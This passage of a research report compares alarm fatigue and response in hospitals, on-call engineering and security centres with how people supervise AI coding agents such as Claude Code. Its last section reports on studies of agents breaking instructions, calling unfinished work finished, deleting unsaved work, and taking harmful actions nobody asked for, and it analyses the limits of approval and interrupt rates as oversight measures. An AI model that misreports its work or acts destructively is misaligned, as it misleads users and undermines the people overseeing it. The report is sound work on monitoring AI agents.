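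The reason seems to be that the huddles reached too few children, on average fewer than one per ward each day. Bonafide and colleagues estimate that on a typical ward with 1,200 alarms a day, huddles at that rate would remove about 61, or 5%, and new patients with frequent alarms could easily cancel that out. They recommend starting with changes that affect every patient, such as better default settings and delays, and using huddles for the patients who still set off many alarms.

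Earlier before-and-after studies reported much larger effects on whole units. In one, an alarm round at night cut alarms in an adult intensive care unit from 168 to 84 per patient per day. The huddle trial tested a different change on different patients, so it doesn't refute these results. But it suggests that a change that works well for individual patients can fail to make a ward quieter. The trial measured only alarms, so it couldn't show whether children on the huddle wards received help faster or slower.

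Automatic messages might cover more patients than a daily meeting can. In a 2021 project by Lehet, Lopez and colleagues, nurses got a mobile phone notification when a patient set off more alarms than the unit's average, so that they could adjust the alarm limits. The total time that alarms sounded fell significantly on four telemetry units, but this was another before-and-after study that measured noise.

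### Who watches and who gets the call

Hospitals can also have another person screen alarms before they reach the nurse. *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a hospital where two medical assistants watched up to 96 patients' heart signals from a central station. They had 15 seconds to dismiss an alert for a seemingly lethal problem, 30 seconds for an extremely fast or slow heartbeat, and 60 seconds for a loose wire or a low battery. If they did not, the system texted the patient's nurse. If the nurse did not respond within the same limit, the message went to the nurse in charge of the unit, and then to the nurse in charge of the monitoring station.

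Over two months the watchers dismissed 87% of 20,775 alerts, or about 300 a day. They cost the hospital around $800 a day, less than $3 for each alert they spared a nurse. The time limits also kept alerts from waiting on one busy person. If nobody dismissed or acknowledged an alert that looked lethal, it would reach the third nurse after about 45 seconds.

But the study could not show whether the watchers would catch a real emergency. None of the 6,954 alerts that looked lethal led to a call for the resuscitation team, so the watchers had no confirmed lethal rhythms to recognise or miss. The study also did not measure how fast the nurses responded to the messages they received.

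Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* gives figures on real emergencies from a much larger unit, where technicians away from the wards watched patients in four hospitals. The technicians could phone the patient's nurse or, if a cardiac arrest seemed close, call an emergency team directly. The clinic also required doctors to give a standard reason for monitoring a patient, which cut the number of patients monitored by 15.5%.

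Over the first 13 months, emergency teams attended 3,243 monitored patients. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour. The technicians detected the change and correctly notified staff in 772 cases (79%). According to Healio (2016), most of the other 207 cases were missed events (176), 15 were process failures, and in the remaining 16 the alarm came at the same time as the call for the team.

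We can't tell whether 79% was an improvement without a comparable figure from before the centre opened. The rate later rose to 84%. A correct notification could still be slow, since the hour before an emergency leaves plenty of time for delay.

Cleveland Clinic instead emphasises its resuscitation rate. Technicians gave emergency teams advance warning about 105 patients. Of these, 27 went into cardiac arrest, and the teams resuscitated 25 (93%). The clinic compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. But these patients were not critically ill, their deterioration gave some warning, and the emergency team had already heard about them, so they would probably have done better than average under any system. Restarting a patient's heart is also easier than keeping the patient alive until discharge, the measure often used in national figures.

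In total, there were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the change and 122 in the 13 months after it. These figures are reassuring about monitoring fewer low-risk patients, but they don't show that the centre prevented arrests. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who was not involved in the study, told Reuters (2016) that proving a benefit would require randomly assigning patients to on-site or off-site monitoring.

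In 2022 simulations by Segall and colleagues, staff responded faster when watchers sat on the patient's unit and when an intermediary passed on the message. These findings give some reason to doubt that off-site monitoring is best. Both could still fit with Cleveland's experience, because an emergency team, like an intermediary, is probably easier to reach than a busy nurse. Response may depend more on whether the person who gets the call is free to answer than on how many people the message passes through.

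### Testing staff without warning

The most convincing improvement in response came from an emergency department at a large American hospital, where researchers ran unannounced tests between 2010 and 2012. They marked an empty treatment room as occupied and connected a device to the monitor to simulate a dangerous heart rhythm for three minutes. Staff passed if anyone came to the room or reacted appropriately at a monitoring screen.

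Staff detected one rhythm in the first 20 tests. The department had largely stopped using its monitoring system. Two of the four computers that ran it did not start, some keyboards were missing, and clinical staff consistently ignored the central screens. Non-clinical staff who sat nearby sometimes muted the alarms without looking at them.

Over the next 17 months, the researchers repaired the equipment and put large screens in busy places. They linked monitors so that an alarm in one room could sound in others, and adjusted the alarm limits to suit the department. They also trained staff to use the system and arranged regular maintenance. In 20 further tests, staff detected 11 rhythms (55%). They noticed eight of ten cases of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, but only three of ten dangerously slow rhythms.

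Response improved even though most of the real alarms were false. During the two weeks of final tests, 124 of the 127 alarms for ventricular tachycardia in real patients were false. Staff still responded to most of the simulated cases, presumably because they could now see the alarm and quickly check it on a nearby screen. A similar change for people who supervise agents would be to show an alert in the window where they are already working, with enough detail to judge it.

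The study had no comparison department, and the researchers changed so many things that nobody can tell which of them helped. Detection may also have risen because the first two people to respond to each test received gift certificates, or because staff who had heard about the tests watched the screens more closely. With 20 tests, the true detection rate after the changes could plausibly be from 32% to 77%. Staff became no faster at noticing the rhythms they did detect, and they still missed nine of the 20 for the full three minutes. Even so, chance does not easily explain a rise from one in 20 to 11 in 20.

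Drills like these also let hospitals measure response latency and the share of missed interventions, because a simulated emergency starts at a known time and certainly needs a response. Responses to real emergencies are harder to measure, since the emergencies are rare and staff may never learn about the ones they missed. Planting known errors among an agent's requests, as Reid and colleagues propose, would allow the same measurements for people who supervise agents.

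### Letting a machine act

An automatic defibrillator can deliver a shock without waiting for staff. Pads on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical signal, and the device delivers a shock if it recognises a lethal rhythm that a shock can stop. In the 18 mock emergencies described earlier, staff took 76 seconds on average to respond and the device took 8, and its shock came 131 seconds sooner. If survival falls by 7% to 10% a minute, the earlier shock would save roughly 15 to 22 more lives per hundred such arrests. The device's response times also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds against 114 seconds for staff, according to *In hospital cardiac arrest*.

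These gains depend on how reliably the device recognises the rhythm. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a European trial, led by Martínez-Rubio, in which 117 patients wore such a device for 1,240 hours in total. It detected every dangerous rhythm and left alone 97.6% of the harmless ones. It treated 35 lasting episodes and stopped all of them, 94% with the first shock. All the false detections occurred in patients whose hearts were being paced electrically, because the device counted part of the normal signal as extra heartbeats.

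Even 97.6% can be too low when the events being detected are rare. If one in 100 changes of rhythm needed a shock, only about 30% of the device's detections would be correct. A second check makes the false detections less serious. Doctors can program the device to wait between 10 seconds and 10 minutes before a shock, and it cancels the shock if the rhythm recovers. In one recorded case, a fast rhythm ended by itself after 24 seconds and the patient received no shock.

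*Automated external cardioverter defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) reports early results from a randomized trial on patients who were free to move around. Of the 95 patients assigned to the device, one developed a dangerous rhythm, and the device shocked him 17 seconds after the rhythm met its programmed criteria. He survived without brain damage. Two other patients received shocks they did not need. One was eating an apple when the device misclassified his normal heartbeat as fibrillation, and the other had set the device off deliberately. Ten patients had to stop using it, four of them because the pads came loose during sleep and set off an alarm.

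No one in the comparison group had a cardiac arrest, so these early results could not show whether the device saved time or lives. The manufacturer also gave one of the researchers a grant. Ali and colleagues called the device safe. That seems too favorable, because it delivered two unnecessary shocks and one necessary one, although neither patient suffered further complications.

The apple case shows how narrow the conditions for safe automatic action can be. The patient's heart signal was weaker than the trial's rules allowed, and the rules also excluded people with seizure disorders or Parkinson's disease. The device would not help at the start of most cardiac arrests in hospital, because only about a quarter begin with a rhythm that a shock can treat.

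Within those limits, automatic action makes sense because waiting is very dangerous. The same device also has an advisory mode, in which it prepares the shock and a person delivers it. This resembles an approval prompt, except that holding back an agent's action usually prevents harm, while holding back the shock allows the patient to die. More false detections are therefore acceptable in an automated check that blocks an agent's commands than in a defibrillator, because an unnecessary block usually only causes a delay. However, harmful commands are harder to recognise than fibrillation.

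## How software engineers on call respond to alerts

Engineers on a software team usually take turns being on call for the team's service, one at a time, for a day or a week. Companies have published detailed counts of the alerts these engineers receive, but much less data on how quickly the engineers act on them.

### From alert to repair

Monitoring software checks a service continuously, for example by counting failed requests, and fires an alert when a reading crosses a limit. *DeepTriage* (2020), a Microsoft paper about sending incidents to the right team, describes the next steps. Each incident has a severity from 0, the most urgent, to 4. For severities 0 to 2, the system phones or pages the engineer on call, who acknowledges the incident and starts investigating. The least severe incidents can typically wait two or three days. Many teams set a time limit, often a few minutes, after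 which an unanswered page goes to a second engineer and then perhaps to a manager.

The engineer who answers an alert may not be able to fix the problem. A large company can have thousands of teams, and incidents often go to the wrong one and then pass through others. An engineer could acknowledge an alert in seconds and still need half an hour to find out that another team needs to fix it.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) divides incident handling into detection, triage (judging severity and choosing a team), diagnosis and mitigation (restoring service). In the earlier inequality, *d* covers detection, response latency *r* ends when the engineer first looks into the problem, and *s* covers the rest. For an on-call engineer, *s* can last hours because many faults are hard to repair until someone finds the cause. A person supervising an agent can often stop it before working out what happened, so long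 repair times are a poor guide to how long it takes to stop an agent.

### What acknowledgement times leave out

An engineer who wakes to a page at 3:00 a.m. can press the acknowledge button at 3:02, fall asleep again and open a laptop at 3:40. The company's records will show a response after two minutes, although the engineer took 40 to start work. The acknowledgement also cancels the call to a second engineer, who might otherwise have been at work by 3:10.

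Average acknowledgement times also usually exclude alerts that nobody acknowledged. Similarly, the Dutch study of newborns calculated its median only from responses within 90 seconds.

Time to mitigate is harder to distort, since it ends only when the service works again. *FixItFlow* (2026), a Microsoft study of troubleshooting guides, measures it from detection to resolution. The study counts only incidents of severity 1 and 2, which go to the on-call engineer immediately, and excludes those that software fixed by itself. This measure also starts at detection, so it leaves out any time before the fault was noticed. It includes both response time and repair time, so a two-hour incident may have been a difficult repair that began immediately or one that nobody worked on for the first hour.

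### Alert storms

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, analysed more than four million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 of its on-call engineers. Experienced engineers estimated that a team could deal with at most 200 alerts an hour from one region. In one *alert storm*, a short burst of alerts, 2,751 arrived between 7 a.m. and noon, or about 550 an hour. One repeating warning of the lowest severity made up around 30% of them. Storms occurred weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers found them very tiring.

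One fault can set off many of these alerts. In an example from Huawei, a storage service ran out of disk space, and two minutes later a database that depended on it could no longer save changes. The storage alert was rated "major" and the database alerts "critical", so an engineer who worked in order of severity would have reached the cause last. One correct diagnosis may therefore settle hundreds of alerts in a storm, unlike in the bursts in the queueing example, where each alert needed its own judgement.

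Alert storms also strain the monitoring system, which may then take longer to generate new alerts, increasing *d* when engineers are busiest.

Many individual alerts were also hard to use. Some had names like "Instance x is abnormal", and 11 of the 18 engineers said such vague names greatly hindered diagnosis. Only four found the company's written procedures for handling alerts helpful, and none of those four had more than three years' experience. These are opinions from a small group at one company, and the study does not report how long engineers took to respond.

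A more recent study, *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), compared the number of alerts with the number of actual incidents at a large internet company. The company is unnamed, but several of the researchers work at Tencent. More than 70% of the company's systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. The table shows nine days of data from four systems.

| System | Alerts | Incidents | Alerts per incident |
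|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 2,853,345 | 138 | about 20,700 |
| Office software | 1,243,259 | 114 | about 10,900 |
| Media | 3,883,293 | 187 | about 20,800 |
| Education | 2,692,964 | 179 | about 15,000 |

The last column overstates the noise somewhat, because a real incident can produce many useful alerts. But even with 100 useful alerts per incident, more than 99% of the alerts would have been unnecessary. Some came from limits that were too strict, and others from routine events such as a scheduled nightly restart. Nobody can read 200 alerts a minute, so engineers at this company must have been routinely ignoring nearly all of them.

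### Security analysts and false alarms

Security analysts do a similar job in *security operations centres*, teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The figure in the title comes from one analyst, who said that 99% of his team's alarms were false but that the team still had to look at them. In the survey, one person said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

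Most of the "false" alarms were what the analysts called *benign triggers*, in which the software correctly detects something that has an innocent explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, because the software couldn't distinguish a sale from a real attack.

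*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examined security alerts at an American supercomputing centre. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114 (0.01%) came from successful attacks. Failed attacks caused another 27%, and harmless activity triggered 49%. The researchers could not explain the rest. Software dealt with almost half of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert.

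The study also gives a rare timed example. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The first alert came at 3:44, when the server began scanning other computers. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, almost three and a half hours later. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while an average computer on the network set off 0.14 in four hours. That many alerts was very unusual, so the delay probably had more to do with the time of night than with any difficulty in judging them.

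Other attacks at the centre support this explanation. More of them began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most during working hours. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Analysts discovered the fewest attacks on Sundays and the most on Mondays. The centre operates around the clock, but with fewer people at night.

A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of false alarms better than these records can. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants judged simulated security alarms. One group had a false alarm rate of 50% and the other had a rate of 86%. The group with fewer false alarms worked considerably faster, and a larger share of the alarms they classed as attacks were real.

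The second result would appear even if both groups judged equally well, for the same reason that rare harm made most alerts false in the earlier calculation. If people in both groups recognised 80% of real attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of false alarms, the share of flagged alarms that were real would fall from 80% in the first group to 39% in the second. The difference in speed is more informative. In the hospital studies, staff often left probable false alarms until later, but these participants were asked to judge every alarm, and showing that an alarm is harmless may take longer than confirming an attack. False alarms can therefore use up time even when nobody ignores them.

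### What engineers say in surveys

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from surveys by software vendors. For Splunk's *State of Observability 2025*, Oxford Economics surveyed 1,855 people in nine countries in February and March 2025. Thirteen percent said they "often or always ignore or suppress alerts". Splunk sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies handle alerts badly.

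ITPro's *IT teams are battling a surge in outages over missed critical alerts* describes the same people as "deliberately" ignoring or suppressing alerts, but Splunk's sentence describes only how often they did so. In its section on the United States, Splunk also gives 13% as the worldwide share of people who often or always *miss* alerts. Missing an alert is different from suppressing one, which can be sensible during planned maintenance. It is unclear whether Splunk asked two questions that got the same result or described one question in two ways.

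The 13% is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that 13% of alerts go unanswered. Respondents ranged from working engineers to senior executives, some of whom probably never handle alerts.

Splunk also reports that 73% of respondents had experienced outages because of ignored or suppressed alerts. This is decent evidence that ignored alerts sometimes lead to outages, but weak evidence of how often they do. One outage was presumably enough for a respondent to be counted, and only 11% said that missed alerts often or always led to outages. When a system produces thousands of alerts a day, it is also easy to find one after an outage that someone should have read.

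In a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software, security staff ignored 62% of alerts, according to Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*. The share may be higher at a busy centre. If the nine analysts at the supercomputing centre had ignored 62% of the alerts that reached them, they would still have had more than 5,000 to examine every day.

### Sending fewer and better pages

Many engineers recommend paging people about symptoms that users notice, such as failed requests, instead of possible causes, such as a busy processor. Modern services can often tolerate a busy processor or a broken machine without affecting users, so alerts about causes may need no action. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of 30 software incidents, gives a simple example of an alert about symptoms, which fires when the share of successful requests falls below a set level.

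Huawei's guidelines similarly tell engineers to monitor readings closely related to service quality. Engineers do not always follow the guidelines, and 16 of the 18 in the survey thought following them strictly would make diagnosis easier. But the researchers did not test whether following the guidelines led to fewer pages or faster responses. Symptoms also appear later than causes. A disk that is filling up may give hours of warning, whereas an alert about failed requests comes only when customers are already having trouble. With agents the delay could be much longer, because people may not notice a missing file until they need it.

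*Error budgets* help teams decide which symptoms are worth paging someone about. A team that promises 99.9% availability accepts that 0.1% of requests may fail, which over 30 days equals about 43 minutes of complete outage. The team might page someone only when failures in the last hour have used 2% of that budget, which means 1.44% of the hour's requests failed. A complete outage would reach this level in 52 seconds, while a fault that affected one request in 500 would never reach it and could wait until morning.

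Google's published on-call rules recommend alerts of this kind, but they describe the company's practice, not a trial, so they don't show how much faster engineers respond. The method also assumes that a few failures are acceptable, which is reasonable for web requests because users can usually repeat them. But an agent could delete something irreversibly and hardly change the failure rate.

The same rules limit incidents to two per 12-hour shift, on the reasoning that handling one properly takes about six hours, including finding its cause and writing a report. This is a sensible way to set a workload, but Google did not compare it with a limit of one or four. A team can also meet such a limit by raising its alert thresholds so high that real problems no longer page anyone.

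Software can group or remove repeated alerts. Huawei's engineers generally considered these methods effective, but Yang, Shen and colleagues note that the engineers could judge this only by feeling. Grouping can discard information. At the supercomputing centre, the monitor combined many scans by the same attacker into one alert that didn't show which computers had been scanned. Almost half of the 14.4 million alerts did not identify a target.

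Unusually, Yu and colleagues report a change in recovery time as well as in the number of alerts. Their software learns which alerts appear constantly whether or not anything is wrong, and removes them. A language model then decides whether the remaining alerts need action and, if so, writes a summary with a likely cause and a suggested repair. On the company's gaming platform, alerts fell by 95%, from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, and the average time to recover from an incident fell from 156 minutes to 21.

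This is a large improvement, but it does not show that engineers responded sooner. They also received a diagnosis and a suggested repair, which may have saved most of the time. The researchers had no comparison system, and they do not report how many incidents the two averages cover or whether the incidents were similar. The filter scored 0.92 for identifying critical alerts, where 1 is perfect. If its errors were evenly split between removing critical alerts and keeping non-critical ones, it removed about 8% of the critical alerts. If nobody noticed an incident because its alert was removed, that incident might not be counted in the average recovery time.

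The company's engineers were cautious about making such changes permanent. The software proposed 1,174 improvements to the rules that generate alerts, and engineers accepted 375. They accepted 81% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules but only 11% of those to silence alerts at certain times, which could easily hide a real fault.

### Ranking alerts and silencing them

Analysts who can't read every alert can start with the most suspicious ones. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that ranks an alert higher if, for example, it is rare or several different alerts concern the same computer. The method ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, on average across eight sets of alerts. Ranking alerts by their existing severity ratings achieved 72%, and random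 order would achieve 50%.

Even with a score of 92%, analysts have a lot to read when true alerts are rare, because on average 8% of the false alerts still rank above a given true one. With 13,800 alerts a day, an analyst would have to go through about 1,100 false alerts to reach that true alert, compared with about 3,900 when ranking by severity. Uetz and colleagues tested the method on recorded alerts and assumed that each takes equally long to judge, so they didn't measure whether analysts would find attacks sooner.

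Another common remedy is to add an exception to a rule that raises too many false alarms. Windows Defender, an antivirus program, removes and restores some of its scheduled tasks during upgrades, and this set off a rule meant to catch attackers who delete such tasks. The rule's maintainers changed it to ignore deletions by the computer's own account. The exception was reasonable, but nobody recorded when to reconsider it.

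*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) counted such exceptions over nine years in a large public collection of security rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular method of attack. Of the exceptions based on a file's name or location, 64% would also apply to an attacker who chose the right filename.

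These figures suggest that people rarely go back to check old exceptions. They don't show how many attacks went unnoticed, because an old exception can still be correct and companies may adapt the public rules before using them. An exception stops alerts that annoy someone, but nobody sees the later alerts it prevents. A person who approves an agent's command many times and then allows it permanently makes much the same tradeoff.

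### Escalation and automatic response

Passing unanswered pages to other people should reduce the number that nobody answers. If three engineers are paged in turn and each misses one page in ten, only one page in 1,000 goes unanswered. This assumes that they miss pages independently, which is doubtful at 4 a.m. or when the outage has disabled the paging system too. If each engineer has five minutes to answer, the third is paged ten minutes after the first.

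Escalation also doesn't help if the last person in the chain dismisses the alert. In 2013 attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's new security software detected the attackers' program and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed it to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. In other organisations, analysts have no power to act. One analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks said his team could only notify the customer and had no authority to shut down communications.

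Target's software could have deleted the malicious program by itself, but staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because analysts who see many false alarms do not trust the software to make decisions that could interrupt the business. Frequent false alarms can therefore slow the response both by making people doubt the alerts and by discouraging them from letting software act.

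From 2020, the supercomputing centre let an automatic system block the source of certain alerts in real time. During the November 2021 attack, the attacker also scanned at least 35 of the centre's other computers, and the system blocked these scans without waiting for anyone. Disconnecting the compromised server required an analyst's decision, and the server stayed connected until 7:11.

This contrast shows how much time automation can save, though it comes from a single attack and the scans were easier to recognise than the original break-in. The centre designed the system to block only obvious attacks, but about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, some of them from security companies that legitimately scan the internet. Blocking an outside scanner by mistake usually does little harm, so the centre can tolerate many such errors. The study doesn't compare how quickly analysts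 found successful attacks before and after the centre introduced the system.

### Comparison with the hospital evidence

Most of the alerts that engineers and nurses receive need no action, and both groups cope by ignoring many of them. Projects to reduce alerts have usually cut their number in both fields, but the effect on response times has seldom been measured. Automatic action has clear advantages in both fields when the problem has a recognisable pattern, such as ventricular fibrillation or a network scan.

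The hospital evidence is better than the on-call evidence on missed alarms, because researchers in Philadelphia filmed the rooms and could see alarms that nobody answered. On-call research relies mostly on records that begin when somebody notices a problem. Of the 30 incidents in *Failures and Fixes*, 15 came from interviews with engineers and 15 from published reports, and people can't describe or report an incident they never knew about. The supercomputing centre had reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, but only 123 gave a starting time, so how long the attacker went unnoticed is unknown for nearly half of the attacks.

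Companies could fill part of this gap with records they already have. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision. It also proposes tracking how much analysts' accuracy declines during a shift. Publishing the uninvestigated rate next to the average acknowledgement time would at least show what share of alerts the average leaves out.

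Unannounced drills, like those in the American emergency department, would provide better evidence. Some companies already cause small faults deliberately to test whether their software keeps working, and they could also record when the engineer on call first did something useful. If they also varied how many false alerts each engineer received that week, they would be running a controlled trial, which on-call work currently lacks.

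## How people supervise AI agents in everyday use

Coding agents keep logs, as paging systems do, so companies can count how often users approve an action, refuse one or stop the agent. In February 2026 Anthropic published such counts for Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. Other researchers have since examined logs that developers made public or interviewed developers about how they work. Together these sources show people's habits fairly well, but very little of this work measures how many harmful actions people miss.

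### Automatic approval and interrupts

The February study tracked automatic approval and interrupts among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interrupts also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

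The rate of automatic approval here is a share of sessions, while the rate of interrupts is a share of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a typical session has about four turns. If interrupts came at random, a rate of 5% of turns would mean that about 19% of four-turn sessions had at least one interrupt, and a rate of 9% would mean that about 31% did.

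Factors other than experience may explain some of the rise in automatic approval. Someone who joined in late September needed about five sessions a day, weekends included, to reach 750 by mid-February. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may be people changing a setting they had never chosen.

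The agent may also do more per turn for experienced users. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. Expertise at a task is different from the number of sessions someone has had, but if new users resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. As users gain experience, they could therefore interrupt more often per turn but slightly less often per action.

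*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table uses only the Claude Code sessions.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
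| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask for clarification | More than users interrupt | About 3% |

Developers who install a logging tool are probably early adopters, yet they interrupted about as often as Anthropic's new users. The 9% figure may therefore not apply to experienced users in general.

The two studies also disagree on whether agents ask questions more often than users interrupt them. Different definitions may explain this. Anthropic's reasons for Claude stopping include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting missing credentials or access (12%). A narrow count of clarifying questions would leave out many of these. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like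 an approval prompt, a question pauses the agent's work, which gives a slow user more time. But it prevents harm only if the agent asks before the harmful step, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

One turn in 1,000 lasts 45 minutes or more. That is roughly one such turn every 250 sessions, so someone with five sessions a day would start one about every seven weeks.

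### What the rise in interrupts means

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would probably interrupt less if they had simply stopped watching, so the figures suggest that many still pay some attention.

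However, the interruption rate could rise without any change in how closely people watch. A user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, but once approval is automatic, the same user has to interrupt the agent instead.

A less reassuring interpretation is that most interrupts are ordinary course corrections and are weak evidence of whether people catch harmful actions. The reasons Anthropic lists for a sample of 500,000 interrupts support this. Users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed their requirements (5%). No category covers preventing damage, though some of the corrections may have prevented it, and about a third of interrupts fall outside the listed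 reasons.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Like a rising intervention rate, a falling one can be a good sign, because a better agent needs fewer corrections.

Users object to an agent's work after its turn ends far more often than they interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, ten times the interrupt rate, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

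To study what such objections are about, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Episodes could fall into several categories. In 38% the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by calling a task finished when it wasn't. In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In another 8% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) it did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

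These figures fit the view that people mostly make ordinary corrections. They are weaker evidence that serious harm is rare, because the study counted only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. The model's severity ratings also matched the researchers' in only 64% of a test sample, so the count of 11 could be far too high or too low. Even if the count is right, the rate is one case in about 1,900 sessions, so a company whose developers ran 5,000 sessions a day would have two or three cases a day.

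### Approval prompts, plans and bypassed checks

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people click through permission prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely.

Users rejected 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which suggests that they do not approve everything they see. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, while a permission prompt may show a single command in the middle of other work. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the 39% rate is not evidence that they are good at spotting danger.

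This attention to plans matches how people divide the work with agents. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The deletion of shared branches described at the start of this report was a decision about how to do the work, and a careful reader could have seen nothing wrong with a plan that said "remove old branches".

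Many users have also set their agents to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

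Such rules change the approval rate even if people decide exactly as before. Suppose a user refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts, an approval rate of 97%. The user then writes a rule that lets 600 routine commands through without a prompt. If they refuse the same 30 of the remaining 400, their approval rate falls to 92.5%. Sessions without checks produce no prompts, so the 97% excludes people who have given up on approving commands altogether.

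The practice behind the 97% figure is also becoming less common. In mid-August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on October 22 it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Users of such checks see far fewer requests. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, says its software interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. Fewer requests could make people take each one more seriously, but neither company reports whether users now read them more carefully.

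### Why these rates are not miss rates

A miss rate is the share of harmful actions that nobody refused or stopped in time. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were harmful, and approval and interrupt rates don't include that information.

A 97% approval rate does not show whether the user caught the harmful actions. If 10 of the user's 1,000 original prompts were harmful, all 10 could be among the 30 the user refused or among the 970 the user approved. The interrupt rate has the same limitation. A user who interrupts 9 turns in 100 may have stopped every harmful action, or may have stopped 9 slow but harmless searches while a harmful command ran in another turn.

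In SWE-chat, the amount of user pushback did not indicate how many security flaws got through. Users interrupted and pushed back at similar rates whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent. Yet the code they accepted had 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of it, compared with 0.15 when both contributed. A scanning program counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed in other ways, so leaving the code to the agent may not explain the whole gap.

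Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm in each. This review is the closest Anthropic has to a record of missed harm in real use. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check.

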